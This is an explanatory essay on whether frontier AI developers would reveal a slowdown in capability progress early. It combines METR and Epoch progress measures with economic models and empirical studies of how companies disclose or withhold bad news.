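# Can frontier AI developers be trusted to reveal capability plateaus early?

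## What a capability plateau is and who would see it first

A capability plateau is a lasting fall in the rate at which a developer's best AI models improve across many kinds of task. Frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models among the strongest in existence, would see one first because they train and test each model before releasing it. Many would also have reasons to stay quiet. Investors fund them, and researchers join them, partly because they expect next year's models to be much better than this year's. If a plateau came, how soon would outsiders find out, and would they learn of it from the developers' statements, spending or hiring?

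As of December 2026, there is no general plateau in AI capabilities. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that on METR's largely software tasks, this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate, in March 2025. Since that first estimate, the best public models have gone from completing tasks of about an hour to tasks of up to 27 hours. Evidence on how developers would report a slowdown is therefore indirect. It comes from single training methods whose returns shrank for a while, from other industries, and from the few cases where outsiders can compare a company's private assessment with its public one.

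### How developers build a frontier model and measure it

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, since a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki also holds that most other techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage.

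Researchers gauge pretraining by pretraining loss, which measures how badly, on average, a model predicts each token of text it has never seen. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely next tokens. Lower is better on both scales. As Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on RL, but researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers rarely publish their loss figures.

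Outsiders mostly rely on two measures of finished models. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in the field, combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), borrows from the statistics of exams. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, Epoch can work out which is harder and by how much, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones. The paper notes that such a scale makes it possible to detect a sudden acceleration. The same scores would eventually show a slowdown too. An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and Epoch treats the scale as linear, so a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

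The other measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them; models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

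Time horizon estimates for individual models are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human timings back into METR's analysis and found that a systematic error in those timings could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That helps anyone watching for a plateau, which would appear as a change in the doubling time.

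### Three events that people call a plateau

People use "plateau" to mean shrinking returns to one method, slower progress overall, or weaker commercial payoff. A developer can truthfully deny one of these while another is happening.

Diminishing returns to one method are a local slowdown, and OpenAI's own loss record contains an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Overall progress continued in those years through RL and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

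Pretraining then recovered. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At the end of 2025, an OpenAI researcher could have concluded from an accurate reading of past results that pretraining was exhausted, and been badly wrong about the next few months. Developers therefore have at least one honest reason to wait before announcing that a method has plateaued.

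A capability plateau here means slower progress across many kinds of task, so judging whether one has occurred requires more than one measure. In April 2026 Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and ranked the curves by how well they predicted unseen results, chiefly over the following six months. Progress had sped up on ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. It had not sped up on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers the possible explanation that developers have aimed RL at work a computer can check automatically, above all code and mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the acceleration to roughly when developers turned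 to reasoning models and RL.

A slowdown could be just as uneven, with progress stalling first in work that nobody can grade automatically, such as negotiating or managing people, while the best-known measures kept rising. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of spotting a break in the trend. Anyone looking for a slowdown would face the same shortage of data, because frontier models come out a few at a time.

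Commercial payoff can weaken while models keep improving. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, centres on the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Narayanan treats reliability as separate from capability, pointing out that an agent that makes purchases can cost its user money in a way that one that writes research summaries does not, and expects the effect on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the gap at Epoch itself, where none of six models, including the two that lead ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee on tasks from its real work. Sales are thus poor evidence of whether models are still improving. They can disappoint while models improve, and they can stay healthy after improvement stops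 because customers may still be finding uses for the models of a year ago.

### Who learns of a slowdown, and in what order

The first people to see trouble would be the researchers who run small experiments. Before a developer commits to a large pretraining run, its staff train a series of much smaller models and fit a scaling law to them, a formula that predicts loss from the amount of computing. A common form is

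L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing used, L∞ is the loss that no amount of computing would remove (some text is simply unpredictable), and A and α are constants that the researchers estimate. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the computing would remove only about 11% of the removable loss. Meagre-looking gains are normal, in other words, and a slowdown in pretraining would appear to insiders as a result worse than the formula predicted. It might begin with a new technique that worked well in small models and lost its advantage as the models grew.

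The large run comes next. The team in charge can compare the loss with the forecast during training, weeks before there is a finished model to test. If the loss is worse than forecast, engineers will first look for other causes, such as a software fault or poor data. After RL, more staff test the model on internal evaluations. If RL has made up the shortfall, the slowdown is limited to pretraining and outsiders may never hear of it. Otherwise, several teams now know about the slowdown.

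Managers receive a summary and interpretation of all this, then decide whether to release the model, delay it, give it a more modest name or train another. Directors and large investors hear from the managers, later and in less detail. Customers find out when a product disappoints them or fails to arrive, and the public learns from customers, journalists and independent testers. Testing adds further delay. METR says that it does not measure every model and that one time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

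Insiders see the evidence first, but they can still be unsure what it means. Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations remained considerably unsure how to interpret it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

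Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside frontier AI companies. It proposes that the companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. A sudden change in how a company divides its computing power might hint at a failed training run, but none of these measurements would show how much better the next model is than the current one.

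How early a developer reveals a plateau depends on the time between when its own staff had good evidence of it and when it told the public. The first date is imprecise because evidence builds up gradually. A workable marker is when managers begin to act on the evidence, by moving computing to another method or rewriting the release plan.

The lag should be compared with the time outsiders would need to notice a slowdown on their own. Suppose the doubling time of METR's time horizon lengthened overnight from 3.6 months to 7.2. After 7.2 months, outsiders would expect horizons to have quadrupled but would find that they had only doubled. Until then, the shortfall would be smaller than a factor of two and easy to attribute to one late release or one weak model. A developer that disclosed the slowdown after two months would be giving outsiders new information, but after ten months it would mostly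 be confirming what they could already see in the data.

### How much a signal is worth

A leading indicator is something observable that changes before the quantity of interest visibly does. Economists watch building permits, for example, because they change before the number of finished houses does. A useful indicator of a plateau must appear early and be more likely to appear if there is a plateau than if there is not. The likelihood ratio measures the second property by dividing the probability of the indicator appearing if there is a plateau by its probability if there is none. Multiplying the prior odds of a plateau by this ratio gives the new odds.

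Suppose an observer puts the chance of a plateau at 10%, or odds of one to nine, before a chief executive speaks. If progress is continuing, the executive reassures the audience 95% of the time and admits to some slowing 5% of the time, perhaps because one method is struggling. In a plateau, those figures are 90% and 10%.

Out of a thousand such situations, 100 would be plateaus, and the audience would hear reassurance in 90 of them. It would also hear reassurance in 855 of the 900 without a plateau. Plateaus would therefore account for 90 of the 945 reassurances, or 9.5%, so hearing one barely changes the observer's initial estimate of 10%. A company's admission of some slowing is more informative, because 10 of the 55 admissions would come from a plateau, which raises the estimate to about 18%, though a plateau remains unlikely.

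The figures are invented, and the 90% matters most. The table shows what would happen if executives in a plateau reassured the public only half the time, with everything else unchanged.

| What the observer hears | Probability if progress continues | Probability in a plateau | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a plateau afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance, guarded developer | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
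| Admission, guarded developer | 5% | 10% | 2 | 18% |
| Reassurance, candid developer | 95% | 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| Admission, candid developer | 5% | 50% | 10 | 53% |

Repeating a guarded developer's reassurances does not make them much more informative. Ten of them would lower the estimated probability of a plateau to about 6% if they were independent, but they would not be, because the same motive lies behind all ten. With a candid developer, one reassurance cuts the estimate nearly in half, and a failure to give one makes a plateau slightly more likely than not.

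## Why silence should reveal bad news, and why it often does not

The last table depends mostly on how often a developer in a plateau would admit it. A well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, implies that it always would, even if no law required it, because investors would take its silence as an admission. Economists have since found several reasons why companies do not behave this way, and most apply to frontier developers.

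### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can state the number, say something vague or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this will state the true number, however low.

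The same reasoning applies to a developer that has seen its next model's results. Suppose the improvement is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest that investors think possible), and investors consider every value equally likely. If no developer published its results, investors would value each one at the average, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. The remaining developers would average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too, and the average would drop to 0.125. This would continue until only developers with no improvement had nothing to gain by publishing, so investors could infer from a developer's silence that its model had not improved.

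Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesperson who knows several facts about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesperson tells them everything that matters to the purchase.

The argument holds only if outsiders know that the company has the information and the company can publish it for free. Outsiders must be able to check what the company publishes, and lying must carry a penalty, such as a lawsuit for fraud or a guarantee the buyer can enforce. Everyone must also follow the reasoning to the end. Milgrom pointed out a further condition, that buyers can tell when the seller is holding something back, and left others to explore the case where they cannot.

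### Whether people reason that far

Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), in *Learning to Disclose*, looked for unravelling among American streetcar companies in the 1890s, where conditions were close to ideal. Investors could be sure a company knew its own earnings. The *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the main financial newspaper of the time, printed the figures for free in a new quarterly supplement, and readers trusted it. Publishing revealed little to local competitors, who could already see how full the cars were.

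About three quarters of the companies reported their earnings in the first supplement, in March 1895, and almost all did in the eighth, in November 1896. The companies still withholding their earnings were weaker on average each quarter, because stronger ones had begun to report. Bourveau and colleagues think many companies at first reasoned only a step or two ahead. For example, a company that expects the others to publish at random will publish only if its own earnings are above average. The economists think the companies then learned from each round, but accept that other explanations of how companies learned could fit the data.

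So unravelling did happen, but it took 20 months in an industry almost ideal for it. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would double five or six times in that period, and outsiders would notice a plateau long before it ended.

Investors may also learn slowly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold information that receivers needed. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got feedback round after round. AI investors seldom get that kind of feedback, because they can learn that a silence concealed a disappointing training run only if someone tells them about the run. OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss is a rare exception, and OpenAI published it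 only after pretraining had recovered.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Grossman contrasted a diamond seller who states a stone's weight, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The doctor's claim is too vague to test, and so is "Our next model is a big step forward." A developer could make a testable claim by promising, say, to release a model with an ECI score above a stated number by the end of June. A developer that never makes such a promise is silent in the economists' sense, even if its chief executive often gives interviews.

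Outsiders can check a model quickly once the developer has released it. Epoch AI publishes ECI scores for individual models, and the best public score on its list of record-setting models rose from about 147 in April 2025 to almost 159 in March 2026. In November 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) already noted that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored a little lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, and that some users found Astra's way of communicating confusing. A developer therefore could not hide for long that a released model was disappointing, but it could keep secret a disappointing model that it decided not to release.

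Even for a released model, the developer chooses which results to announce. Milgrom analysed a version of the sales problem in which buyers have time to consider only a few facts. The seller presents the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one they have seen. A reader who treated a launch announcement this way would not be misled, but still would not know whether an unreported result was slightly worse than the reported ones or had stopped improving altogether. Progress might stall first in work that computers cannot grade, and the announcement would then be a poor place to look for the stall.

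### What secrecy is worth

Publishing results can also cost a company something, even when the results are good. In 1983 the accounting researcher Verrecchia added this cost to the unravelling argument. Economists call it a proprietary cost when it comes from rivals learning something useful. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version in which a company publishes only if its value is above a threshold T, which satisfies

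T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

Here c is the cost of publishing, and the right-hand side is the average value of the companies that stay silent. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

If developers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and those below a threshold T stay silent, investors value the silent ones at their average, T/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing at cost c or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent and investors value them at 0.1. A developer at 0.15 would be left with only 0.05 after publishing, so it is better off silent. Investors can't tell whether a silent developer is at 0.19 or 0, and the unravelling stops. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

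Outsiders learn less from silence when developers place more value on their secrets. With the same numbers, a plateau defined as any improvement below 0.1 has a 10% probability, as in the earlier example. If publishing costs 0.1, half of the silent developers are in a plateau. If it costs 0.25, only a fifth are, because every developer with an improvement below 0.5 stays silent.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are good evidence that secrecy matters to frontier developers, but the kind of secret matters too. Smith's notes distinguish news that would lead competitors to do less from news that would lead them to do more. A developer can claim to be far ahead, which might discourage some rivals, without explaining how it got there, which would help all of them.

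A proprietary cost is therefore a better explanation for secret methods than for secret scores, and it would be a weak excuse for refusing to say whether models were still improving. A developer that admitted a method had stopped working would still save rivals the expense of finding out, and it could lose customers and staff to them. Verrecchia's model does not capture these effects because its proprietary cost is the same for good news and bad.

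Disclosure should do a developer less competitive harm over time, as rivals discover the same thing. Verrecchia (1983) notes that the threshold for publishing falls as this harm does, which could help explain why companies delay some accounting figures. A developer might likewise wait a year, until everyone else had moved on, to reveal that a method had stopped working.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is anything to hide

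Secrecy does not explain why managers withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined this puzzle using the example of a forecast of annual earnings that would move the share price without changing the earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news, because managers without news cannot convincingly prove that they have none.

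Frontier developers are in a similar position. Suppose that outsiders put the probability that a developer has seen its next model's results at p. If it has seen them, it publishes any result above some threshold x*. The silent developers then include those with no results, who make up 1 − p of all developers and whose models will turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. They also include those with results below x*, who make up p × x* of all developers and average x*/2. Investors value a silent developer at the average of the whole group. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so

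x* = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × x* × (x*/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × x*]

Multiplying out gives

p × x*² + 2(1 − p) × x* − (1 − p) = 0

If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is x* = s/(1 + s). A developer stays silent with probability s, and a silent developer is hiding results with probability 1 − s.

| Probability that the developer has results (p) | Publishes results above (x*) | Probability that it is silent | Probability that a silent developer is hiding results | Probability of a plateau after silence (10% before) |
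|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 14% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 91% |

If outsiders think the developer is 50% likely to have results, a developer with results will hide any result in the bottom 41% of the range. Most silent developers then have nothing to report, so silence barely raises the probability of a plateau. If outsiders put the chance at 90%, a developer with results hides only the bottom 24%, and silence triples the probability of a plateau. At 99%, it hides only the bottom 9%. That still includes nearly every result that counts as a plateau here, but outsiders can now infer that silence probably means a plateau.

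A developer whose model is still in training stays silent in all three cases. Its model is worth 0.5 on average, but investors value the developer at 0.41, 0.24 or 0.09, depending on the case. It would gain by proving that training was unfinished, for instance by letting an auditor confirm when the run was due to end.

A developer expecting bad news would prefer outsiders to know as little as possible about its training schedule. In a 2011 model by the economist Grubb, companies benefit from a reputation for rarely having information, because investors then judge their silence less harshly. Keeping the dates of training runs secret also leads outsiders to judge silence less harshly, whether or not the developer intends it.

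Smith thinks Dye's model fits drug companies well, because clinical trial results can be checked and arrive at times investors cannot predict. It fits earnings forecasts less well, since managers nearly always know something about their company's earnings. A developer between releases is an intermediate case. It always knows something about its progress from small experiments and half-finished runs, but it may not yet know how its next large model will turn out.

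Outsiders do get some help from release dates. Epoch AI's list includes five OpenAI models released between August 2025 and March 2026, with gaps of about two months at most. If a developer with that record went six months without a new model, outsiders would become surer that it had seen some results and did not like them. In the table, they would move from the first row towards the third. A developer in trouble would then publish fairly poor results first and the worst last. The gap might also have an innocent cause, such as a pause for safety work or a late delivery of chips.

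### Why bad news comes in clusters

A company can publish its results at any time but cannot take them back, so it has a reason to wait if other news is on the way. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, extended Dye's model to a company that expects public news about its market. If the public news is good, investors will think better of every silent company, perhaps better than its results justify. If the news is bad, the company can still publish its results afterwards. Acharya's summary of the paper describes a possible blackout before the public news, when companies volunteer nothing.

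Suppose that outsiders are 90% sure that each developer has its results, so developers whose improvement is below 0.24 stay silent. One developer then admits that a method everyone relies on has stopped working, and outsiders decide that nobody's improvement can be above 0.5. The threshold falls in proportion, to 0.12. Before the admission, a developer at 0.15 gained by staying silent, because investors valued silent developers at 0.24. Now they value them at 0.12, so it does better by publishing, while a developer at 0.05 still stays silent.

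The developer at 0.15 would present its results as reassurance, since they are better than outsiders now fear. But as Jung and Kwon (1988) noted in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, a company that can respond to bad news at once with its own figures had probably been withholding them.

*Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) gives two examples from other industries. When Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, other banks made similar announcements. When the waste company Chambers Development wrote off costs connected with its disposal arrangements, other waste companies did the same. The companies that followed may have been waiting for someone else to go first, or they may not have looked hard at their own accounts until a competitor's announcement made them.

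If Acharya and colleagues are right, admissions that AI progress was slowing would arrive late and close together. The public news that triggered them might be one developer's admission or a bend in METR's or Epoch's trend lines. A clear bend might take about seven months to appear, as in the earlier example, and outsiders would learn little from admissions that followed it. The developers with the worst results might still stay silent.

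Good public news, by contrast, slows disclosure in this model. This is a reason for caution in December 2026, when models are improving quickly across the industry. If one developer's progress stalled now, strong releases by competitors would raise outsiders' expectations of that developer too, giving it more reason to delay disclosure.

### Leaks, mobile staff and rivals

All of this assumes that a company can keep a secret, and AI developers may not be able to. Many people would know about a failed large training run. If 100 people knew, and each had a 1% chance per month of telling a journalist, there would be a 63% chance of a leak in the first month and a 95% chance within three. These numbers are invented, and the real rate may be lower because staff who own shares in the company have the same reason to stay quiet as its managers. But even at a much lower rate, the news could leak within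 the seven months that outsiders might need to spot the slowdown themselves.

Staff who change jobs spread information between competitors without making it public. Even an engineer who is careful not to reveal trade secrets may steer a new employer away from a method that failed at the old one. Once competitors know about the failure, the old employer gains less by hiding it, and in Verrecchia's model should become more willing to discuss the failure publicly.

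Outsiders often cannot tell whether a leak is true, however. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) studies disclosure when investors will hear a report that may be accurate or made up. Managers who must decide before they know what the report says disclose less than they would without it. Investors may still be better informed overall, because they also learn from the report. If managers see the report first, they disclose more after bad reports than after moderately good ones. So the possibility of leaks might make developers disclose less in general, while an actual leak about a disappointing run could push one into replying.

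Competitors would help most to reveal a plateau if only one developer had slowed. The others would announce their progress, and customers and investors would ask the quiet one what was wrong. If the whole industry had reached a plateau, nobody would have good news to announce, but outsiders could still learn from the shared silence. In the first row of the table, one developer's silence raises the probability of a plateau from 10% to 14%. If five developers, each with a 50% chance of having results, were all silent, the probability would rise to about 44%, assuming that a plateau would affect all five and that their other reasons for keeping quiet were independent. A shortage of chips that delayed every developer's training run would make their joint silence much less informative.

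More sources do not always leave the public better informed. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that the effect can depend on whether hiding or publishing information is costly. Under some conditions, when hiding is costly, each company's openness encourages the others to be open. When publishing is costly, companies can hold back more because others are speaking, and the audience can end up worse off with more companies or better outside information.

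A headline result from an AI developer is easy to publish and hard to hide from hundreds of colleagues, but the method behind it is valuable to competitors and too complicated to pass on as a rumour. Leaks and rivalry should therefore reveal a slowdown well before its cause. Without knowing the cause, outsiders would have trouble telling whether one method had stopped producing gains or progress as a whole had slowed.

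## How often company managers hold back bad news

A manager's silence is more informative when managers usually have news to share, and economists have tried to measure how often they do. Their best evidence comes from companies listed on American stock exchanges. These companies must report their earnings every quarter, and their managers may also forecast those earnings in advance. Researchers can therefore compare what managers volunteered with the later results.

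### Larger falls than rises

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) concluded in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* that managers, on average, delay bad news. They studied announcements of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and found that share prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news. This is the pattern they would expect if managers released good news at once but let bad news accumulate.

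A hypothetical company receives one piece of news a month, each worth 1% of its share price. Its managers publish good news on arrival and bad news in batches of five, so investors see rises of 1% and falls of 5%. In a run of five bad months, the first piece waits four months and the last is published at once, for an average delay of two months. If the news arrived weekly, the price changes would be the same but the average delay would be two weeks. Larger falls than rises are therefore a sign of delay, but they don't reveal its length, which is what outsiders waiting to hear of a plateau would want to know. The example also assumes that investors don't treat silence as a bad sign. If they marked the shares down a little in each quiet month, the final fall would be smaller.

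Dividend cuts could move share prices more than dividend rises do even if managers report everything promptly. In Baker and Wurgler's model, from *Dividends as Reference Points* (2011), investors treat the last dividend as a benchmark and mind a cut more than they welcome an equal rise. Managers also dislike cutting dividends and may do so only when the trouble is serious, in which case the bad news behind a typical cut is bigger than the good news behind a typical rise. Neither explanation easily accounts for another of Kothari's results, which Cheng, Cho and Kim (2017) describe in *Managers’ Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures*: managers withheld more bad news when their own wealth depended more on the share price.

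Other researchers look for sudden crashes in individual companies' share prices, on the theory that managers who hide bad news for years eventually have to release it all at once. Deng, Jiang and Young (2017) used this idea in China, where a higher risk of crashes after a political event would suggest that politicians or well-connected managers had suppressed bad news before it. Researchers can use this method to compare groups of companies, but it is a poor guide to any one company, because a crash can also follow news that nobody had in advance.

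Outsiders can sometimes infer bad news from a postponed announcement. Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay* describes companies that postponed their announced earnings dates. Their shares returned −1.77% between two days after the change and one day after the results, and their earnings were typically worse than expected. Companies that moved the date earlier were more likely to have good news. By analogy, a late model would be some evidence of disappointing results, provided that the developer had publicly named a date.

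### How many silences hide something

Price reactions cannot show how many silent managers had anything to hide, because outsiders cannot observe what those managers knew. *How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020) estimates the number by fitting an extended version of Dye's model to managers' annual earnings forecasts. It estimates that managers face some obstacle to forecasting 35% of the time, mainly a lack of information worth releasing. Managers who do have information withhold it 17% of the time. When a company is silent, there is a 24% chance that its managers are withholding something.

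In 100 company-years at those rates, managers would be able to forecast in 65 and unable to in 35. They would publish the forecast in 54 of the 65 and withhold it in 11. The company would therefore be silent in 46 years, and in 11 of those (24%) managers would be hiding information.

Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, sets out the simplest way to get from a count of silences to an estimate of hidden information. It assumes that possible results follow a bell curve and that managers care only about the share price. Two equations then link the quantities:

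Frequency of silence = u + (1 − u) × Φ(τ)

τ = −(1 − u) × φ(τ) ÷ [u + (1 − u) × Φ(τ)]

u is the share of managers who have nothing to report. The threshold τ is the result below which an informed manager stays silent, measured in standard deviations from the average. Φ(τ) is the share of results below the threshold, and φ(τ) is the height of the bell curve there. The second equation is Dye's condition that a manager at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, written for results that follow a bell curve. It gives τ for any value of u, and the first equation then gives the frequency of silence. A researcher counts how often companies were silent and uses the equations to solve for u.

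If companies were silent in 46% of years, these equations would give a u of about 24% and a τ of about −0.56, which is quite different from the published estimate.

| Of every 100 company-years | Full model | Simplest model |
|---|---|---|
| Managers have nothing to report, or cannot report it | 35 | 24 |
| Managers have information and publish it | 54 | 54 |
| Managers have information and withhold it | 11 | 22 |
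| Share of silences that hide information | 24% | 47% |

Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022) explain in *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research* why a count of silences is not enough to measure concealment. Frequent silence could mean that many managers know nothing, or that most know something and many of them hide it. Two models can fit the same number of silences even though one implies twice as much concealment as the other.

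The full model uses more data to narrow this down. Companies that forecast one year tend to forecast the next, so the model assumes that managers who have information one year are likely to have it the next. After a company publishes a forecast, investors know that its managers had information, so they have more reason to be suspicious if it publishes none the following year. The model also uses actual earnings, because managers who stay silent before poor earnings are more likely to have been hiding something than those who stay silent before good earnings.

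The mix of good and bad news in published forecasts shows how much managers care about the share price. Managers who did not care about it would publish good and bad forecasts equally often, while those who cared about nothing else would never publish a forecast below a certain threshold. Published forecasts contain more good news than bad, but some are bad, so managers must have other motives as well, and the model allows for these. The economists then look for the parameter values that make the observed forecasts, silences and earnings most probable.

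Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic estimate that investors' scepticism about silence cuts withholding by a third, and that the remaining withholding makes investors only 3% more uncertain about earnings. These estimates give some support to the unravelling argument.

If developers behaved just like these managers, the share of plateaus they hid would probably be above 17%, because 17% is an average over all results and managers mostly withhold the bad ones. Suppose that a plateau falls among the worst 10% of possible results, as in the earlier examples. Developers would hide 17% of plateaus if they chose what to withhold at random, and all of them if they always withheld the worst 17% of results. The published forecasts lean towards good news, which suggests that managers do not withhold at random, but the earnings data do not show how far above 17% the share would be.

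Even if developers hid every plateau, silence would be weak evidence of one. In 100 cases with ten plateaus, all ten would be among the 46 silent developers, so silence would raise the probability of a plateau from 10% to about 22%. The other 36 silent developers would have harmless reasons.

### Bets against the company

Short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, try to learn what its managers know. They appear to know about disappointing earnings several months before the public does, according to *Short interest returns and fundamentals* by Akbas, Boehmer and colleagues. If short sellers are unusually active in a company's shares, its managers may well have bad news.

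Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used short-selling data to identify companies whose managers probably had bad news. They measured short selling in each company and removed the part that other factors could explain. Where the remainder was high, companies published less bad news, both in their earnings guidance and in 8-K filings, the reports that American companies must make after major events. Managers disclosed more bad news when lawsuits were a greater threat, and less when they had stronger reasons to support the share price.

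The method depends on short sellers being right. If they bet against a healthy company, its managers have no bad news to disclose, and the study would wrongly count their silence as concealment. Akbas and colleagues also leave open where short sellers get their information. The method would be of little use for frontier developers, because a company whose shares do not trade has no short sellers, and bets against Google's parent reflect its advertising business as well as its AI models.

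Managers under this kind of pressure can also publish bad news in a form that few people will understand. *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior* (Li, 2015) found that managers made annual reports containing bad news harder to read when short selling was more of a threat. Companies can also black out parts of the contracts they file, supposedly to protect commercial secrets, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* proposes that some do it to hide bad news. Readers could suspect the same of any redaction by an AI developer, since they can't tell whether a blacked-out passage describes a valuable method or a failed one.

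### Companies that warn early

Other research has found that managers sometimes volunteer bad news. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, examined 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. They made only about one voluntary earnings disclosure for every ten quarterly reports, but they did use these disclosures to warn of poor results, which may reduce the risk of lawsuits or damage to their reputation.

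According to Skinner, good-news disclosures tended to give a figure or a range for the whole year's earnings, while bad-news disclosures tended to be remarks without figures about the current quarter. These warnings came before the quarterly report, which was at most a few months away, but they may still have come long after managers first knew, so Skinner's findings and Kothari's can both be right.

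Once managers decide to warn, they often tell investors nearly everything. *Earnings Preannouncement Strategies* looked at companies that commented on a quarter's earnings shortly before the official announcement. Companies with bad news released essentially all of it in advance, while those with good news released only about half. The official figures then met or beat investors' expectations.

Companies that routinely update their forecasts also seem to release bad news sooner. *Once Is Not Enough* (Tang, Yao and Zarowin, 2015) covers 37,150 forecasts of annual earnings from 1996 to 2011. In 1996 managers updated only about 10% of their annual forecasts during the year, but after 2006 they updated nearly 90%, and more than half of the companies that issued annual forecasts updated them every quarter. The paper measures how quickly news got out by how much of the year's total change in analysts'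 forecasts had happened by each date. Companies that never updated were about equally quick with good and bad news. Those that updated every quarter were quicker with bad news than companies that never updated, and slower with good news.

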